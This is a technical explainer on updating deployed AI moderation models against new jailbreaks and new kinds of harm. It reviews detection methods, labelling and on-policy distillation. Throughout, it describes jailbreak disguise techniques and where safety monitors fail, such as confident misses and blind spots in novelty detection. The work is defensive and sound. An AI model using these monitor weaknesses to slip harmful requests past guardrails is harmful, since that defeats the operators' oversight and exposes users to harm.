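# Keeping a deployed moderation model up to date with new attacks: online policy distillation and self-adversarial evolution

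## What a deployed moderation model does and why it goes out of date

A moderation model, or moderator, is a machine-learning model that checks whether the text people send to a chatbot or other AI assistant breaks a content policy, which is the operator's written rules on what is allowed. It usually checks the assistant's replies too. Papers also call it a guard or guardrail model. Companies run one as a separate component because the assistant's own safety training is expensive to change and sometimes fails. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that disguise a forbidden request to get it past that training.

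A deployed moderation model goes out of date because its developers train it on the attacks and harms they know about and freeze its weights at release, while attackers keep developing new attacks. Two methods could keep it learning after release. In online policy distillation, a stronger model corrects the moderator's own outputs on current traffic. In self-adversarial evolution, the moderator trains against an attacker that also improves.

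### What the moderator reads and emits

Qwen3Guard, an open family of moderation models from Alibaba, is a typical example. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a streaming version that receives the user's prompt at the same time as the assistant and returns a label. The surrounding software then determines whether to stop the conversation. If the conversation continues, the moderator also checks each token (a word or a piece of one) that the assistant produces, so the software can cut off an answer partway through. In a test on 813 human-annotated responses, the first token the moderator flagged was in the first bad sentence about 86% of the time.

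Another version processes the complete text before writing a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, along with a category such as violence or self-harm. If the text is an assistant's answer, it also reports whether the assistant refused. This version is slightly more accurate because it has the full text.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (Alibaba-AAIG, 2026) describes a model that gives its decision in the first token it generates. That token names a risk category, and its probability serves as a confidence score. The operator sets a separate threshold for each category. After the label, the model can also write an explanation, which is useful for an audit. Because the explanation comes after the label, it is a justification of the verdict and not necessarily a record of what produced it.

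These models are far smaller than the assistants they usually guard. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and YuFeng-XGuard in 0.6 and 8 billion. A moderator runs on every request, and on every token when moderating a streamed response, so any delay or computation it adds affects all traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. A model this small also takes little compute to retrain, which makes frequent updates feasible.

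Neither family learns anything after release, so someone has to train a new version to cover whatever the training examples left out. The Qwen Team trained the full-text version on about 1.19 million examples, under a content policy with nine harm categories. The YuFeng-XGuard developers used 2.8 million examples and 28 categories.

### Measuring a moderator

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day and 1,000 of them are attacks. The moderator flags 900 of the attacks, so its recall, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 90%. It also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, is 0.5%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is only about 15%, because just 900 of the day's 5,895 flags are attacks. Harmless requests outnumber attacks 999 to one, so even a 0.5% false positive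 rate produces more than five times as many false flags as correct ones.

Papers mostly report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it comes to about 26%. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests, the same moderator would wrongly flag five of the harmless ones and score an F1 of about 94%. Test sets are often rich in harmful items (in one that the Qwen Team built, 862 of 1,412 prompts are harmful), so a published F1 helps in comparing moderators but is a poor guide to how many flags will be right in deployment.

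An attack family is a group of attacks that share one technique or one kind of harm. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 attacks belong to a new family, and the moderator catches only 20% of them. It catches 40 of the new attacks and 720 of the other 800, so overall recall falls to 76%. That is disappointing but not alarming, even though 160 of the 200 new attacks get through.

The daily count of flags also barely changes, falling 2.4% from 5,895 to 5,755. The operator doesn't have the recall figure, because calculating it requires knowing how many attacks went undetected.

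A poor score can also mean that the moderator and the test follow different rules. The Qwen Team scored its 8-billion-parameter model twice, once counting "controversial" verdicts as unsafe and once counting them as safe. On the Aegis benchmark, which has strict rules, F1 was 91.4% when controversial verdicts counted as unsafe and 76.0% when they counted as safe. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation benchmark, counting them as safe gave the higher F1, 81.3% compared with 68.8%.

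### New disguises and new harms

A moderation model can fall behind in two ways. It may miss a familiar harm in a new form, such as a request for malware rewritten in classical Chinese, or a new kind of harm in ordinary wording, such as a plain request for help with gambling if the model wasn't trained to treat gambling as forbidden. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, which describes a self-updating moderator that the security company Sangfor runs in production. They also scored frozen models from other developers on six threats that had slipped past Sangfor's own moderator between April and June 2026. They did the scoring offline, but almost all the test examples came from live traffic.

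| Test set (F1, %) | Gap | Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Qwen3Guard-8B | YuFeng-XGuard-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical-Chinese rewriting | New disguise | 86.4 | 93.4 | 89.0 |
| Role-play framing | New disguise | 80.5 | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| Mathematical-symbolic obfuscation | New disguise | 65.9 | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| Gambling facilitation | New harm | 50.7 | 63.2 | 84.2 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | New harm | 33.8 | 55.4 | 88.8 |
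| Territorial-sovereignty misinformation | New harm | 27.1 | 21.2 | 10.6 |
| Mean of six general benchmarks | – | 83.2 | 85.6 | 88.4 |

New harms were a bigger problem for Qwen3Guard-8B than jailbreaks. It averages about 47% on the three new harms and about 86% on the three jailbreak disguises, where it does no worse than on the general benchmarks. The territorial row needs some caution, because whether a statement about disputed territory counts as misinformation depends on content policy, and a model can hardly apply a rule it wasn't given.

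A moderator's score on a disguise also depends heavily on which version of the disguise it is tested with. Ming and colleagues ran a second test for each of the three disguises, using prompts reproduced from a published attack of the same type. On classical Chinese, Qwen3Guard-8B's score fell from 93.4% on the live traffic to 61.1% on the published attack. On the other two, its score was higher on the published attack, rising from 86.3% to 96.9% for role-play and from 77.6% to 91.4% for mathematical-symbolic obfuscation.

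Model size matters more on new threats than on the general benchmarks. The smallest Qwen3Guard trails the largest by only 2.4 points on those benchmarks, but by 6 to 22 points on five of the six new threats. If that holds elsewhere, the main drawback of a small moderator is that it does worse on new attacks.

An outdated moderator can miss harmful requests and also flag harmless ones. Sangfor's model, as released on 30 March 2026, caught 42.6% of the harmful gambling requests. On role-play, it caught 97.4% of the harmful requests but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. In effect, it treated role-play itself as a sign of attack, which is a failure for people writing harmless fiction.

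A laboratory test found a larger drop, though the evidence is weaker. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten frozen moderators on prompts from public datasets and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for a model that scored only 56.2% on the public prompts.

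The new prompts mostly wrap a request in business or research language. In one example, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. Many reasonable content policies would allow this request, so some of the 57-point drop probably comes from disagreement about the rules. Young also acknowledges that the cause is uncertain: the models may have seen the public prompts in training or overfitted to their style, or the new prompts may be harder.

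### Two meanings of "policy"

The word "policy" means two things in this literature. A content policy is a written set of rules. An output policy, the machine-learning sense, is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible outputs, such as 0.7 for "unsafe" and 0.3 for "safe" for a given request. Policy distillation copies an output policy from one model to another. The SingGuard Team's *SingGuard* (2026) uses both senses, since its moderator reads a content policy at run time and its smallest version was trained by on-policy distillation.

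The model's output policy is π_θ(y | x, P), where x is the content being judged, P is the written content policy supplied with it, y is the verdict, and θ represents the model's weights. An operator can change the model's behaviour by editing P, which takes minutes, or by changing θ, which requires training.

Editing P is the right fix when the rules have changed, and the rules are often specific to one business. No standard list of harms includes offering refunds, but *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Air Canada became legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

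Models differ widely in how well they follow a rule they have just received. LlamaGuard3, Meta's moderator, scored an F1 of 13.1% on custom rules written by Hoover and colleagues, partly because their test also includes jailbreaks and violations spread over several turns. YuFeng-XGuard-8B was trained specifically to follow new rules, though its 0.6-billion-parameter version was not. The 8B model scored 91% on newly added e-commerce rules. When the new rules widened or narrowed an existing category, it scored 75%, and about a third of its flags were wrong.

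SingGuard reached 74.15% accuracy under changing rules, compared with 64.65% for the general model used as a comparison. These are benchmark results, not measurements on live traffic, and about a quarter of SingGuard's verdicts were still wrong. The SingGuard paper warns that putting a rule in the prompt does not guarantee that the model follows it. It also accepts that, by design, the moderator may label a risk safe if no active rule covers it.

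A new rule does much less against a new disguise. The content policy already forbids the malware request in classical Chinese, so there is no missing rule to add to P. The model fails to connect the text to the rule, and its ability to make that connection depends on θ. The operator could write a rule that flags anything in classical Chinese, but that would also block harmless requests, much as Sangfor's model did with role-play. A rule that describes the disguise, with an instruction to judge the underlying request, might help a model that can already read the disguised text, but it can't give a model that ability.

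### The steps of an update round

Changing θ after release means going through an update round, one pass from a detected failure to a new released version. It has six steps:

1. Detect inputs that the moderator misjudges.
2. Label them, which means deciding what the right verdict was under the content policy.
3. Build training data, since a handful of failures is rarely enough, and include harmless look-alikes so that the model doesn't learn to flag the form.
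4. Train the new version.
5. Test it on the new attacks, on the old ones and on harmless traffic.
6. Release it, and start watching again.

On-policy distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on outputs it generated itself, while a stronger teacher model scores them. This combines labelling, data collection and training, because the student's outputs are the data and the teacher's probabilities replace the labels. Somebody still has to decide which traffic to use the teacher on, and if the teacher fails to recognise a disguised attack, the student will learn the same mistake. SingGuard's developers used the technique before release to bring a 2-billion-parameter model closer to an 8-billion-parameter one. From here on, "online policy distillation" means repeating on-policy distillation after release, on live traffic.

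Self-adversarial evolution starts earlier, at detection. An attack generator searches for inputs that the moderator gets wrong, ideally before any customer sends them, and those inputs become training data. The generator then trains too, and searches again. This works well for new disguises of known harms, because only the form of the input changes. It works much less well for new harms, because a generator can't search for violations of a rule that nobody has written down. The first signs of those usually have to come from real traffic.

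## Finding new attacks in live traffic

An update round starts from a known failure, but the moderator's verdicts don't show which of them are wrong. In the earlier example of an assistant with 1,000,000 requests a day, the moderator labels 100 attacks "safe", along with 994,005 harmless requests. The operator needs information beyond the verdict to find those attacks.

### Reports from users and customers

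The simplest way to find new harms is through people who come across them. Sangfor learns of new kinds of harm in its production system mainly from customers, according to Ming and colleagues. For example, a bank might notice that the moderator let through requests for gambling help. For new jailbreaks, Sangfor's blue team (its in-house security staff) also collects examples from its own attack exercises, recent papers and security forums. The team gathers at least 30 examples of a technique before an update begins.

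User reports can reveal a harm that no model recognises and no rule covers yet, but they depend on somebody reading the conversation and having a reason to complain. A person who has just got malware out of a chatbot won't report it. Someone whose harmless request the moderator blocks will notice at once, so user reports are probably more useful for finding false positives than missed attacks.

### Low confidence

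A moderator's verdict comes with a probability, so the operator could send the uncertain verdicts to a reviewer. This only works if the moderator is less certain when it is wrong. But *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the nine moderators it tested on 12 public datasets were overconfident. Several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

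Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, looked at confidence on the missed attacks alone. The study covers three small detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or email that the assistant reads. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed while the type of attack changed. The measure, called severity, is

S = (1/|M|) Σ (1 − pᵢ)

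where M is the set of missed attacks and pᵢ is the probability of an attack that the detector gave to missed attack i. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but severity was always between 0.99 and 1.00. The average missed attack therefore got an attack probability of 1% or less, and at most about a tenth of the misses can have scored above 10%. Reviewing the uncertain verdicts would have turned up very few of them.

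The usual calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can hide this problem. One detector's error was 0.06 over all inputs but 0.91 over the attacks alone, because harmless inputs dominated the average. These figures come from a single-author preprint about a narrower kind of detector, but its results agree with those of Liu and colleagues. Low confidence is probably still useful for finding borderline versions of familiar attacks.

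### Disagreement with a second model

The operator can also run a second model on traffic that the moderator passed, and review what it flags. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, did this with a moderator in which a language model applies written rules. They tested it on 100 conversations from a public dataset, not on live traffic. A general-purpose safety check flagged eight conversations that the specialised rules had missed. The system generated 24 attack variations from those eight and made five edits to its rules, and F1 rose from 86% to 93%. The published algorithm computes both scores on the same conversations that supplied the failures, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

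Ming and colleagues point out that this method can't find attacks that the second model also misses. False alarms are another problem. Suppose a second model catches 80 of the day's 100 missed attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. The two models then disagree on 80 attacks and about 9,940 harmless requests, so a reviewer reads about 125 conversations for each attack found.

A second model may do better if it judges the assistant's response, because an answer to a disguised request is often in plain language. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, built a system of this kind, called active monitoring. It has three steps:

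1. Check the assistant's response with a moderation service, and continue only if the response is harmful.
2. Use a language model to separate the harmful question from the text around it, which may be a reusable jailbreak.
3. Insert ten other harmful questions into that text, each about a different type of harm, and send the results to a small model. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the text is a jailbreak.

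Piet and colleagues decided against using their own trained detector for the first step because it would discard the attacks it misses. In a laboratory test on prompts from 2023, active monitoring missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. The trained detector missed 0.2%, but active monitoring found some attacks of unfamiliar types that the detector missed. Active monitoring only applies to requests that the moderator passed, since a blocked request has no response. It will also miss a new harm if the moderation service in the first step doesn't recognise that harm.

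### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers read a random sample of the requests the moderator passed, without needing a reason to suspect any of them. They use the share that are attacks to estimate how many the moderator is missing overall. This makes audits the most trustworthy source for estimating recall, but reviewers have to read many requests to find a rare attack.

Suppose an attack makes up 1 in 10,000 requests and the moderator passes all of it. The chance of seeing at least one case in n audits is

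1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If an attack appears in one of every 10,000 audited items, a reviewer needs 10,000 audits on average to see the first case, and has a 37% chance of seeing none in that many. The chance of seeing at least one reaches 50% after 6,932 audits, 95% after 29,956 and 99% after 46,050. At a minute each, 29,956 audits take about 500 hours, and that assumes the reviewer recognises the attack. Collecting the 30 examples that Sangfor uses to start an update would take about 300,000 audits on average.

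The operator needs far fewer audits if another method can first narrow the pool. If that method selects a group of requests in which 1 in 100 is the attack, 299 audits give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The operator should still audit some of the remaining traffic, because the selection method will miss some kinds of attack.

### Distance from the training data

One way to narrow the pool is to look for requests unlike anything in the moderator's training data. Sangfor's system does this with a nearest-neighbour novelty score. An embedding model turns each conversation into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the mean cosine distance to the ten nearest training examples:

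s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

Here φ(x) is the vector for conversation x, and the sum runs over its ten nearest training examples x′. A score near 0 means the training data contains at least ten very similar texts.

Sangfor scores each training example against all the others and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of these leave-one-out scores. The system groups live conversations that score above the threshold into clusters, and sends only clusters of at least 30 conversations to the blue team.

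In an invented case, a moderator has 2,000 training examples, and 20 of them have leave-one-out scores above 0.30. The threshold is therefore 0.30. Three requests arrive:

| Request | Distances to the ten nearest training examples | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to boil an egg | 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16, 0.17, 0.18, 0.19 | 0.145 | No |
| How to win at baccarat with a betting system | 0.34, 0.36, 0.37, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44, 0.44 | 0.400 | Yes |
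| How to set up a newly released phone | 0.05, then nine at 0.40 | 0.365 | Yes |

The phone question closely matches one training example, but the average over ten still marks the topic as new. Suppose the service handles 50,000 requests in a day. Even if they all resembled the training data, about 500 would score above the threshold, because it is set to leave out 1%. Clustering reduces how many of these the blue team has to review. If 45 of the kept requests are about betting systems, 38 are about the phone, and no other cluster reaches 30, the team reviews only those two clusters. It confirms betting as a new harm and dismisses the phone as a harmless change in what people ask about. Once betting examples are in the training data, Sangfor recomputes the threshold, and similar requests no longer look new.

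The score doesn't use labels, so the system could discard a harmful betting request because it is close to harmless training examples about gambling addiction. Rare attacks also take time to form a cluster. An attack that makes up 1 in 10,000 requests would appear five times a day on this service, so the operator would need to pool about six days of traffic.

Sangfor uses the score in production only to look for new harms. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new jailbreaks unreliable because jailbreaks vary so much. Their experiments don't measure how many threats the score found or missed.

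### AdaptiveGuard

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) used distance to trigger updates automatically. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service chatbot, but tested the method only in the laboratory.

Their moderator is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, which is small even for a moderator. They trained it on 19,138 short prompts labelled safe or unsafe, and added a second training objective that used 17,176 jailbreak prompts. This objective uses an energy score,

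E(x) = −T log Σ exp(zᵢ/T)

where the zᵢ are the model's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" and T is a constant. The energy is low when at least one raw score is high. The out-of-distribution loss is

L_OOD = mean[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + mean[max(0, m_out − E(x′))²]

The first mean, over ordinary prompts x, penalises energies above m_in, and the second, over jailbreaks x′, penalises energies below m_out, so training pushes the energies of the two groups apart. The total loss weights L_OOD and the ordinary classification loss equally.

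After training, the detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the training data varies in each direction:

d_c(x) = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

Here f(x) is the model's internal representation of the prompt, μ_c is the average representation of class c (safe or unsafe), and Σ is the covariance matrix. If a prompt's distance to the nearer class exceeds the 99th percentile of training distances, the detector flags it and the system runs an update.

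Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks made with ten techniques, including role-play templates, ciphers, computer code and translation into Zulu. The detector found 95.5% of them, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts in the test, or 3.5%. At that rate, a million ordinary requests would trigger about 35,000 unnecessary updates.

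The updates use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For each technique, Yang and colleagues set aside 50 jailbreaks for testing and trained on the remaining detected ones, one at a time. Recall on the test jailbreaks peaked after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard under the same procedure. F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% when they updated all the weights.

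In that test, Yang and colleagues reset the model to its original state before each new technique. A deployed moderator would have to keep its updates, so they also ran one model through all ten techniques without resetting it. Recall was 100% on every technique. When they stopped training on each technique as soon as recall reached 95%, average recall was 98%, with lows of 86% for Base64 (a standard text encoding) and 92% for Zulu.

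These results are weaker than they look. Yang and colleagues tested the model on each technique as it learned that technique, so the scores don't show whether it still caught the first technique after learning the tenth. The update and test sets also contained only attacks. A model that had learned to flag everything written in Zulu would have scored 100% on the Zulu test, and the ordinary prompts wouldn't have revealed the mistake because they contained no disguised text.

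Ming and colleagues later ran AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six new threats. The detector flagged nothing for two of them, territorial-sovereignty misinformation and physical-harm misinformation, because the requests used ordinary wording. AdaptiveGuard therefore received no updates for these threats, and its F1 was 18.80% on the first and 70.05% on the second. The detector flagged 20% to 60% of the examples of the other four threats. Ming and colleagues trained AdaptiveGuard on all of these examples, including those the detector missed, and it reached 86% on gambling and 93% to 94% on the three jailbreaks. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, but the failure makes sense because Yang and colleagues had trained the detector to separate jailbreaks from plain language, which includes misinformation such as a false claim about a border.

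### Labelling what turns up

An unusual request may be harmless, so somebody has to label it before training. At Sangfor, the blue team spends about two hours per threat confirming the failure and describing what separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Software then generates and checks the training examples. An update takes 16 to 24 hours in total, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the labelling and retraining by hand.

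Finding a new attack can take much longer than labelling it. Suppose an attack makes up 100 of a service's 1,000,000 daily requests, and the moderator misses all of them. About 67 to 100 of these requests get through during an update of 16 to 24 hours, and 167 to 375 during the manual process. If the operator relies on auditing 1,000 random requests a day, it takes 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack at least once, and by then about 3,000 of these requests have got through.

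When attacks are rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can make most of the examples labelled harmful wrong. Suppose a review queue holds 10,000 requests, 100 of them attacks, and reviewers label 5% of each kind wrongly. They label 95 attacks as harmful, along with 495 harmless requests. About 84% of the requests labelled harmful are then actually harmless, and a moderator trained on them would learn to block harmless traffic. Reviewing whole clusters reduces this risk, because a reviewer can compare many similar requests before deciding.

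Automatic judges can be much less accurate than that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on AI responses to attacks, taken from a set of 6,642, and found that on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. Another automatic judge had already marked all of these responses as harmful, so the test left out the easy refusals that make up much of real traffic. Ming and colleagues also found that a general-purpose judge tended to give a betting guide and an anti-gambling warning the same label, so they gave it the blue team's description of the boundary instead of asking it whether the text was harmful.

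The cheapest way to label live traffic is to use the moderator's own verdicts. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of human-labelled data, then retrained it every week on its own verdicts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its recall over the following months was 99.7%, the same as with correct labels, compared with 95.8% without retraining. The test favoured this approach, because about three-quarters of the jailbreaks came from 76 recurring templates and they assumed that attackers weren't adapting to the detector. If a new attack gets past such a detector completely, the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that label.

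## Learning from a stronger model by online policy distillation

A stronger model can give the moderator more to learn from than a team's labels for new attacks. It gives a probability for every possible output instead of one right answer, and it can score far more traffic than people can review. How much the moderator gains depends partly on the source of the answers that the stronger model scores.

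### The teacher's answers and the student's own

In off-policy distillation, the student learns to reproduce answers written by the teacher. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trained a moderator on teacher-written rationales, which are explanations that lead up to a verdict. The teacher received the content policy, a piece of text and the correct verdict, and wrote a rationale for that verdict. Wang and colleagues then discarded any rationale that misapplied the content policy or didn't support the verdict, because a moderator can contradict its own rationale, for example by describing a harmful request and then labelling it safe. Training on the filtered rationales made such contradictions less frequent.

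This method trains the student only to continue the teacher's text, but after release the student has to continue its own, which may be worse. Given a malware request in classical Chinese, a strong teacher might begin, "This asks for malware in an old literary style." A small student might begin, "The user wants help with a classical poem." None of the teacher's rationales start that way, so the student has not been trained to recover from this mistake.

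On-policy distillation trains the student on a rationale that the student wrote itself. The teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in that text. After the sentence about the poem, the teacher might put a high probability on "However", and training makes the student more likely to write it there.

The idea comes from imitation learning, where a program learns a skill by copying an expert. A program that learns to drive from recordings of an expert sees only the positions the expert gets into, so a small steering error can take it somewhere unfamiliar. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learner drives, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. In their analysis, total error can grow with the square of the number of steps under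 plain imitation, but only in proportion to the number of steps under DAgger.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) applied this to language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. Their method, generalized knowledge distillation, has the loss

L = (1 − λ) · mean over fixed answers of D + λ · mean over student-written answers of D

where D measures how far apart the teacher's and student's probabilities are at each token. With λ = 0, the student trains only on a fixed set of answers. With λ = 1, it trains only on answers it has just written. The developer chooses both λ and D.

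### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Its value depends on which model comes first:

Forward KL: D(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) ln(T(v)/S(v))

Reverse KL: D(S ‖ T) = Σ S(v) ln(S(v)/T(v))

Here T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to output v. Suppose the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.4. Then, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms),

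Forward KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ 0.55

Reverse KL = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 0.75

Forward and reverse KL both reach zero only when the student also gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9, so with two labels they move the student in the same direction. Forward KL weights each output by the teacher's probability, so the penalty comes mainly from the student giving too little probability to "unsafe". Reverse KL weights by the student's probability instead, so the penalty comes mainly from the student giving 0.6 to "safe" when the teacher gives it only 0.1.

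The difference between forward and reverse KL is easier to see with more than two outputs. Suppose the teacher gives 50% to "violence", 45% to "self-harm" and 5% to "safe", and the student gives 98%, 1% and 1%. Forward KL is about 1.46 and reverse KL about 0.61. Forward KL penalises the student heavily for almost ruling out self-harm, while reverse KL penalises it less for concentrating on one of the teacher's main answers.

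*SingGuard* combines the two in a weighted sum, calculated on answers that the student wrote:

L = α · D(T ‖ S) + (1 − α) · D(S ‖ T)

With α = 0.5, the loss for the first example is about 0.65.

The choice matters most when the student is confidently wrong. The next table keeps the teacher's probability of "unsafe" at 0.9 and compares the earlier student with one that gives "unsafe" only 0.01. "Push" is the rate at which the loss falls as the student's log-odds of "unsafe" rise, and it measures how strongly the example affects training.

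| Student's probability of "unsafe" | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 3.82 | 2.22 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

For the confident mistake, forward KL gives a gradient about 13 times as large as reverse KL does. Missed attacks are often confident mistakes, as Biswas found with prompt-injection detectors. If an operator uses reverse KL alone, the worst misses may therefore have little effect on the update. This figure comes from the formulas rather than an experiment, but it is a good reason to keep some forward KL in the loss or to train on hard labels as well.

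### When the verdict is a single token

On-policy distillation helps by training the student on text it wrote itself, but a moderator that outputs a single label token writes no text before the label. The loss for input x is the divergence between the teacher's and student's label probabilities for x, and it is the same whichever label the student would have chosen. DAgger's advantage is that error grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of steps, so it also disappears when there is only one step.

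Streaming doesn't change this, because the assistant writes the growing answer that the moderator reads. A model such as YuFeng-XGuard outputs its decision before its explanation, so the decision doesn't depend on any text the model has generated either. If a moderator outputs a label and then a category, the category depends on the label, but such a short output leaves little room for errors to build up.

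For a moderator that outputs one token, online policy distillation amounts to training on a teacher's probabilities for current traffic. This can still be worth doing, because a probability of 0.6 marks a request as borderline, which a plain "unsafe" label doesn't, and live traffic contains attacks that the original training data lacked. But any improvement would come from the choice of inputs and the quality of the teacher, not from having the student write the answers.

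If the moderator writes a rationale before its verdict, the benefit returns, because the verdict then depends on text that may already contain a mistake. But training on rationales may not improve direct verdicts. In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026) used answers with written reasoning to distill a 14-billion-parameter model into a 1.5-billion one. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the distilled model beat the original student on three when it wrote out its answers. When scored by its probabilities for fixed answer choices, which is close to the one-token case, it beat the original on only two and fell 10.5 points on another. Akhondzadeh and colleagues think this scoring method suits such models badly. But a moderator that emits only a label has to choose between labels by their probabilities, so its developers should test it with the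 same method.

### Whether a moderator needs a rationale

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model twice on the same 127,465 examples, once to write a rationale and then a verdict, and once to give only the verdict. Average F1 on public benchmarks was 81.35% with rationales and 81.42% without. On a smaller model of another design, rationales lowered F1 from 80.02% to 72.97%. Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that gives only labels. Its F1 was 82.90%, slightly above the 82.50% of a published 3-billion-parameter moderator that reasons first. Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning moderator.

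The rationales also had little effect on the verdicts. When Na sampled new rationales for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of the inputs, which suggests that the verdict was mostly fixed before the model wrote anything. If so, token-by-token correction may improve the rationales more than the verdicts.

These are laboratory results on fixed benchmarks, and Na accepts that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve the scores. On a harder test, in which the rules change, the 8-billion-parameter model in *SingGuard* was 71.95% accurate when it answered directly and 74.15% accurate when it first checked the rules one by one. Checking the rules raised the time per item from 0.43 to 7.28 seconds. On ordinary text, writing out the checks raised F1 by half a point on users' queries and lowered it by about 0.7 points on assistants' responses.

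In a third mode, the model gives the label first and adds a rationale only when the label's confidence is low. This mode reached 73.83% under changing rules and took 0.67 seconds. It is a sensible compromise for ambiguous rules, but it won't help with confident misses, because the model doesn't write a rationale for them.

### Results from training before release

*SingGuard* distilled its 8-billion-parameter model into its 2-billion-parameter model in a single training run before release, using prepared prompts rather than live traffic.

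| Average F1 (%) | 2B student before | 2B student after | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 87.56 | 90.29 | 90.99 |
| Images with text | 85.32 | 89.24 | 90.92 |
| Text queries | 86.24 | 86.31 | 87.40 |
| Text responses | 86.12 | 87.75 | 87.70 |
| Mean of the four | 86.31 | 88.40 | 89.25 |

On average the student closed about 71% of the gap with the teacher, but it gained only 0.07 points on text queries, the inputs a text moderator has to judge before the assistant answers. The paper's main results list the finished 2B model at 86.61% on those queries instead of 86.31%, but even that is a gain of less than 0.4 points. The teacher scored only about a point higher on them, so the small gain may reflect the teacher's limits as much as the method's.

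The comparison does not include a student trained on the teacher's own answers. It therefore shows that this student improved with distillation, but not that the improvement came from having the student write its own responses. The comparison also omits the changing-rules test, although the developers chose distillation partly to help the small model with new rules.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, did compare the two kinds of distillation, but for assistants that refuse harmful requests rather than for moderators. Their teacher was a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into its original training data. The students were ordinary models of the same size. Shang and colleagues measured each student's attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning it on school mathematics problems.

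| Training method | Attack success before maths training (%) | After maths training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 0.16 | 5.16 |
| Off-policy distillation | 0.31 | 15.47 |
| Ordinary safety training only | 2.58 | 14.16 |

The two distilled students were almost equally safe at first. After the harmless maths training, attacks succeeded three times as often against the off-policy student, which ended up slightly worse than the model without distillation. This matters for a moderation model that gets an update every few weeks, because each update can damage what earlier ones taught.

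However, the on-policy student trained with reverse KL and the off-policy student with forward KL, so the result could be due to either the loss or who wrote the answers. The students also wrote full responses, which give on-policy training much more to learn from than a moderator's label does.

### Running distillation on live traffic

An online version repeats the process after release:

1. Sample current requests and responses, both from the cases that detection methods pick out and from ordinary traffic.
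2. Save the moderator's own output for each one, with the content policy that applied at the time.
3. Send each input and output to the teacher, within a fixed budget, and collect its probabilities.
4. Train the moderator on the new examples together with some older ones.
5. Test the new version, load it into the running service, and start again.

For moderators, this full loop is still a proposal. Sangfor does update a moderator in production, but trains it on teacher-written justifications.

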